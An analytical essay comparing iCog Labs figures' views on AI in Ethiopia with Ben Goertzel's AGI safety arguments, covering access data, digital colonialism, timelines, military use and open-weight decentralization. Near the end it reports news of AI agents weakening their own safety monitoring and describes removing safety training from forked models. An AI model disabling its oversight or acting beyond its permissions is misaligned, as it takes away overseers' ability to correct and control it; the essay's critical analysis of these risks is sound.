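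The project also fits Okolo's advice. She thinks building a large language model for every African language is unrealistic and prefers small models that run on phones.

### Using AI, building it and governing it

A country can use AI without being able to build it, and can build useful products without having any influence over AGI, but Aseffa and Tsegaye often write or speak as if Africa either has AI or doesn't.

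Using AI requires access, and the figures for access in Ethiopia differ greatly. One comes from *Digital Africa post the pandemic*, a nationally representative survey by Research ICT Africa.

| Source | Who is counted | Date | Share online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ICT Africa | Adults, by survey | After the pandemic | About 15% |
| World Bank | Population | 2024 | 19% |
| Addis Fortune | Population | 2024 | About 35% |
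| Ethiopian government | Population (58 million users) | 2025 | 45% |

Growth alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Phone companies can count one person several times, whereas survey figures come from asking people directly, so the true figure may well be below the government's. Mobile broadband covers 98 per cent of the population, but even on the government's figure, more than half are offline. Many people cannot afford a phone or lack the electricity to charge one. In 2021 a smartphone cost almost 97 per cent of an average month's income, according to GSMA. The government says 63 per cent of Ethiopians, and 45 per cent of those in the countryside, have electricity.

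Aseffa says a laptop and a brain are sometimes enough to build AI. Addis Fortune describes Hassab AI, a local company that spent three years training software to transcribe Amharic speech and grew from two people to ten. By May 2025 it had five major clients. But many developers struggle to afford even a laptop. An entrepreneur told GSMA that a $2,000 computer can cost $5,000 to $6,000 after import duties.

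Training a leading AI model is far beyond these means. A technology company told GSMA that Ethiopia had storage available but not computing power for training, and currency rules make it hard to rent computing power abroad. The government calls the country's AI computing capacity limited and plans clusters of specialised chips. Aseffa's claim could hold for AGI only if a much cheaper design, perhaps Hyperon, overtook the large models. Whitehead reports that the World Bank advises adopting and adapting existing AI before pursuing frontier ambitions, which fits Leyu but not iCog's AGI research.

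A drawback of following the Bank's advice is that somebody else then owns the technology. Renata Avila of the World Wide Web Foundation described this to Undark as "digital colonialism", a form of power over large numbers of people without their explicit consent. She wanted local people to design AI in their own languages and benefit from their own data. The Global Center on AI Governance goes further in an essay on AGI and Africa, arguing that Africans are already part of the AI industry, mining minerals in Congo and doing data work in Kenya, and that the problem is their position in it. In this view, leapfrogging is a faster route to a goal that richer countries chose. The University of Cape Town's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes a similar critique, in which Africa supplies labour and data while others get the ownership and the value.

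This criticism applies to iCog's own business, since foreign clients usually own the code that programmers in Addis Ababa write for them. GSMA reports a concern that Ethiopia could become an outsourcing hub that neglects its own needs. Leyu will be the usual kind of data work with better pay if foreign companies take the data and keep the profits, but Ethiopians can set terms for the data's use if they keep control of it.

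A say in AGI would mean influence over whether a powerful system is built, what it is for and when to stop it. None of the projects provides that. Neither a graduate of a coding class nor a ministry in Addis Ababa takes part in the decisions of a laboratory in California or Beijing. iCog's programmers contribute to one AGI project, Hyperon, but not to those of the leading laboratories. African governments have begun to act together, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members signed a declaration on AI at the Kigali summit. Okolo thinks its success will depend on whether they keep their commitments. They could use it to agree on rules for their own markets and data, which would give them some bargaining power with foreign companies but no control over what those companies train elsewhere.

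Abiy argued for national control at the October 2026 summit, saying that "our institutions should decide how those tools use our data". National control would answer part of Avila's complaint, but it would not reassure Tsegaye, who expects African rulers to abuse this kind of power. The government also plans a national data authority, and whether ordinary Ethiopians gain from it will depend on who can overrule it.

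## Where these views match Ben Goertzel's and where they differ

iCog Labs works from Goertzel's AGI designs, and Aseffa was in touch with him before the company existed, so it is no surprise that their views overlap. But Goertzel has written far more than Aseffa or the company, including replies to the main objections, and some of those replies conflict with what Aseffa and his colleagues have said.

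### Why Goertzel expects AGI to go well

In 2010 Goertzel wrote an essay against what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He attributed the idea to the Singularity Institute, an American research group that had helped to fund OpenCog. The essay is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

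Goertzel could not find a full argument for this, so he put one together. Its premises were that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, that human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them, and that a clever enough AGI would improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. He found the first premise plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed a great deal over time, and he expected gradual progress before any sudden takeoff. He also doubted that a proof of safety was possible, because nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

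In October 2025 Goertzel returned to the idea of a randomly chosen mind in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that developers will start from some version of human values and raise their "mind children" from there, rather than pick a mind at random. He also thinks intelligence and kindness tend to go together, since mammals are smarter and more compassionate than reptiles.

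The point about random minds is good, but the animals are weak evidence. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) themselves mentioned a counterexample, that humans exploit less intelligent creatures and rarely change their diet because of it. Goertzel is also hopeful because training can influence how language models behave. If so, an army or a fraudster can train them to have other values, which counts against any natural link between intelligence and kindness.

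His mathematical argument is more careful. Goertzel described it in 2026 to Liron Shapira, a much more pessimistic podcast host, in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The argument uses fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. The hope is that an AI's compassionate goals will stay the same each time it rewrites itself. Goertzel thinks this is likely for a well-designed superintelligence that starts out compassionate, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. A system at roughly the human level couldn't do that nearly as well, and he has no proof for that stage. He also hasn't convinced himself that an AI with bad values would become good.

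The argument therefore helps least in the early period, when people would have to get the goals right. Goertzel told Shapira that getting them right is not especially hard and compared it to raising children. Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion may be built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said developers would have to build the equivalent into an AI.

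His team had not yet done so. Its OmegaClaw agent, which joins a language model to Hyperon's memory and can rewrite its own code, sometimes disabled itself or badly misread what its user wanted, so the developers had it test changes on a clone first. The goal system meant to make it compassionate was due by the end of that summer.

### The risks he grants, and his reason for hurrying

Goertzel has long acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous. In the 2010 essay he accepted that it could wipe out humanity in the worst case, though he worried more about "nasty humans" using early systems for destruction. By 2026 he placed the greatest danger between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might race to make their systems rewrite themselves faster. When Shapira asked him for the probability of doom, he jokingly answered "π percent" because he thinks nobody can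 estimate it.

He also thinks the world is dangerous without AGI, because of nuclear and biological weapons, and hopes AGI would help protect people from them. Goertzel and Pitt had another reason for hurrying, which was that the same AGI ideas would produce slower progress on the weaker computers of 2012 than on later ones, so an early start would give ethical theory time to keep up. They wanted this done before people with little interest in ethics had the tools to develop AGI quickly.

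That argument mostly no longer applies, because the powerful computers now exist. Goertzel still wants to go faster. Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's research, and he said yes, because he expected his own team to reach AGI first anyway. That reason is much riskier, because it fails if he is wrong about who is ahead.

### His forecasts and how they turned out

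Around 2007 Goertzel gave several talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". AGI did not arrive by 2017. He told Shapira that humanity hadn't really tried until ChatGPT showed investors and governments what was possible. That describes the funding fairly, but the condition makes his forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

His newer forecasts are easier to check, although none of the periods they cover has ended yet. In the 2026 debate he expected human-level AGI around 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2032. In spring 2026, Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that it could come in 12 to 18 months, but that 36 to 48 months was also quite possible, which gives a range from spring 2027 to spring 2030. He had also spoken of "one to three years" in an undated Cointelegraph interview, *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*.

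If OpenAI's president was right in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is about at the level of AGI, Goertzel's central estimate for AGI's arrival was a few years too late. His 2025 claim that scaled-up language models would not lead to AGI would also be in doubt. He could reply that the newest systems add memory and other tools to the language model, as he had recommended.

Another old forecast, by Goertzel and Pitt, has done better. They predicted that even after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the public think AGI was close, countries would compete to build it rather than agree on a ban. They argued that the benefits would be too obvious and that cheating on a ban would be hard to detect.

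### Fear in rich countries and trust elsewhere

In June 2025 Goertzel published an article with Betelhem Dessie, iCog Labs' chief adviser. They contrasted the existential fears about AI in rich societies with the trust people have in it elsewhere, and argued that alignment should come from collaboration rather than "rigid and ham-handed guardrails". Aseffa did not co-write the article. Because Dessie advises iCog, it is closer to a company view than Goertzel's solo writing, but it is not company policy.

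Trust is poor evidence of safety, since people may trust a chatbot because it is useful without knowing how it behaves when nobody is watching. The contrast also oversimplifies iCog's own history. Goertzel found his audience in Addis Ababa unenthusiastic about human-level AGI in 2012, and Tsegaye, a co-founder, has written at length about what could go wrong.

Collaboration is a good way to decide whose values an AI should have. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people with opposed views to work through possible futures together, as negotiators had done in South Africa at the end of apartheid, until they found a position in which everyone recognised enough of their own views. But agreement among people doesn't make a machine keep to what they agreed, so Goertzel relies on the design of the system for that. In the abstract of his SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Path to Robust deAGI*, he contrasts building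 AGI that is "structurally aligned" with adding safety patches afterwards.

### The comparison point by point

| Subject | Aseffa | iCog Labs | Goertzel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | *Homo sapiens* gone between 2028 and 2038 | AI beyond the human level by the 2040s (old page), no date now | Human-level AGI around 2029, far superhuman within about three years more | Similar direction, different dates and events |
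| Loss of control | A danger, in paraphrase only | "Safe" AI, unexplained; Tsegaye gives warnings | A real risk, but permanent human control is not the aim | Partial disagreement |
| Merging with machines | The safer course, in paraphrase only | No known position | Desirable for those who choose it | Partial agreement |
| Open source | Yes, with mass teaching | Works on open-source AGI | Yes, within a network that is hard to copy | Agreement on the principle |
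| Military use | No known position | "Military science" welcome (old page), not mentioned now | Against an AGI arms race | Possible conflict with the company, silence from Aseffa |
| Africa's part | A builder of AI | A source of AI pioneers, later of talent | A possible home of AGI, and a region at risk | Broad agreement |

The shared vocabulary is partly Goertzel's. He published "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto" in November 2023, according to his own list of posts, and put "Beneficial AGI" in the title of his 2025 conference paper on Hyperon. iCog now promises "beneficial AGI for humanity" on its home page. Their use of the same phrase doesn't show that they have the same plan for safety.

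Goertzel's view on loss of control is the furthest from ordinary safety thinking. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he writes that humanity has always been out of control and that this is fine. He would settle for an AI that never does anything terrible to people, even if its deeper values are strange. Tsegaye's warning about idealists who underestimate the alignment problem fits Goertzel fairly well, whether or not Tsegaye had him in mind.

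Goertzel told Shapira that an AGI could become significantly superhuman within six to 12 months, far sooner than on Kurzweil's timetable. If Goertzel is right, merging, which is Aseffa's way of staying safe, would need to be ready almost as soon as AGI is.

Goertzel is more pessimistic about Africa's transition than about the final result. He expects rich countries to pay people a basic income as machines take over their work, and asks who will pay it in the Central African Republic. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he warned that mass unemployment in countries that can't afford a basic income could lead to terrorism and "fascist crackdowns". Aseffa had a similar fear about jobs in 2018, but he answered it with a programme for Ethiopians to build AI themselves. Goertzel, as a founder of iCog, supports that too, but training programmers doesn't provide an income for everyone else.

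### What may be lost, and who gets to choose

Aseffa's 2018 prediction that everything "we value now" would disappear sounds much bleaker than Goertzel's optimistic writing, but part of the difference is tone. Goertzel also expects huge changes and has mixed feelings about humanity's eventual replacement by something greater. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that people who change won't miss what they were, just as adults don't usually mourn the person they were ten years earlier.

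Aseffa seems to care more than Goertzel about what a changed humanity would keep. In his later interview, he wanted religion, culture and family to survive, and he did not assume that new beings would be content without them.

They differ mainly on choice. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that he wanted to become a "transhuman superbeing" but did not want anyone forced to do the same, and that the "good old fashioned human race" should continue if some people wanted it to. In 2026 he distinguished a gradual transition that people consent to from one that pushes the species "through a one-way door". Neither Aseffa's 2018 forecast nor his later view, in Lewton's paraphrase, that merging is inevitable leaves much room for people who would rather stay as they are. Aseffa may well support a right to refuse, but he has not said so in his known interviews.

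Aseffa and Goertzel also want humans to merge with technology for different reasons. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, listed enhancing humans by merging them with technology among the points on which he and Goertzel agreed. Goertzel sees merging mainly as an opportunity, while Aseffa, in Lewton's paraphrase, sees it as protection against losing control. Goertzel and Pitt considered a plan close to Aseffa's main one, but only as a fallback if friendly AI turned out to be impossible. In that case, they wrote, people could avoid building AGI or fuse with it before the gap in intelligence grew too large.

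### Military work

The old iCog page listed military science among the uses of its software, but Goertzel has repeatedly warned about military uses of AI. He told Shapira that a system built to help one country dominate the others was much less likely to become a benevolent superintelligence than one built to help people. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* he objected that OpenAI cannot limit its models to defensive uses if it sells them to an American military that has promised to "go on offense".

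The two positions are in tension but don't flatly contradict each other, because the iCog page referred to software in general, which an army can use for tasks such as ordering spare parts. Goertzel and Pitt called most military AI of the time relatively harmless because it handled logistics. Goertzel has not avoided the defence industry either. In his spring 2026 announcement, he invited experienced managers from several regulated industries, including defence, to join OpenBGI, his new organisation for building open AGI.

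Both iCog and Goertzel would need to say which military work they refuse. A ban on weapons would still permit planning software that helps an army choose its targets. Aseffa has made no known statement on this, and his having studied at a military college is not evidence of his opinion.

### Testing the case for decentralization

Aseffa, iCog and Goertzel agree most closely that no small group should own AGI. Aseffa argues that everyone else would depend on that group. Goertzel and Pitt added that secrecy is unreliable, because members of an elite group can defect or outsiders can take the group over by force.

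Goertzel has tried to build organisations on this principle. OpenBGI has a commercial arm and a separate foundation, which is to permanently control the mission and the open code. He wants to avoid what he thinks happened at OpenAI, where a non-profit with "no money and no teeth" lost out to the business. He also started the Beneficial AGI summits, the first of which was in Panama City in 2024. The organisers counted over 1,100 participants from 22 countries, including those online.

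The second was in Istanbul in October 2025. In Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025), the futurist David Wood describes a session that participants were supposed to organise for themselves. The app for proposing topics was buggy, so the organisers put a sheet of paper on the wall. Wood concluded that "decentralisation is hard!" Governing a superintelligence through a network would be much harder than organising a session this way.

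The concentration of power that Aseffa feared has largely happened. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, are only months behind. This supports Goertzel's view that a leading company cannot keep a capability to itself for long, but it also means that criminals can soon get the same capability.

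In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote that dangerous knowledge was already public, but that terrorist groups seldom included people with the skill to turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this gave. This protection is weaker now, because a capable AI can supply much of the missing skill.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33. The removal lowered the score far less than the model's general improvement had raised it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that the weights became public on 4 November. Anyone with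 enough computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot made the safety decision alone, so open weights did not give the public a say in it.

Goertzel accepts much of this. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* he calls ordinary open weights "trivially forkable", meaning that anyone can take a copy, remove its safety training and develop it separately. He proposes instead running Hyperon on a blockchain network in which many AI agents share and constantly update a model of the world. A thief could copy the code but not the network, so the copy would fall further and further behind.

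A stolen copy of the network may still be dangerous even if it falls behind. Suppose the network starts with a capability of 100 and doubles every year, while the copy starts at 40 and grows by 25 per cent a year. Making a certain weapon takes a capability of 60. After two years the network is at 400 and the copy is at 62.5. The network's lead has grown from 2.5 times to 6.4 times, but the copy's owner can now make the weapon. Goertzel raises this problem himself and asks what happens if an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network is enough to design a deadly virus. He concedes that no design makes this kind of threat easy to deal with, but replies that secrecy at a large company would not reliably prevent it either.

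Goertzel's solution also creates a problem for Aseffa. Users of ordinary open-source software who dislike how the owners run a project can copy the code and continue without them. That freedom is a large part of why open code reduces dependence. Goertzel wants to make leaving unattractive, and he plans a cryptographic method to make copying the network harder. If it works, a developer in Addis Ababa will depend on the network and on whoever governs it. Goertzel admits that rich participants could take control of a system that gives more votes to those with more money, and that his remedies, such as giving weight to reputation, are only planned. Aseffa's worry about "a few small groups" could then apply to the largest holders of a digital token.

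Goertzel's claim that the world has no choice is also somewhat circular. He argues that governments cannot enforce a pause because AGI will run on ordinary, scattered computers. But the leading models still come from companies with enormous data centres, and Hyperon is supposed to change this. He is working to remove a means of control while citing its absence as a reason to adopt his design. He could answer that somebody else would remove it anyway, which is possible but still a prediction.

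Even a network with no bad actors would have to deal with the AI's own aims. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In two cases described that month, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These cases support Goertzel's complaint that a closed company is not safe just because it is closed. But they aren't evidence for open release, which could put an agent with the same fault on private computers where nobody might report it.

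Goertzel replies that people can inspect Hyperon by reading its chains of reasoning, searching the AtomSpace and looking at the programs that MOSES produces. That would be an advantage over a language model, whose reasoning is much harder to trace. Still, a person can't read millions of chains of reasoning. OmegaClaw, Goertzel's most advanced agent, also gets much of its ability from a standard language model, and that part is as opaque as the systems he criticises.
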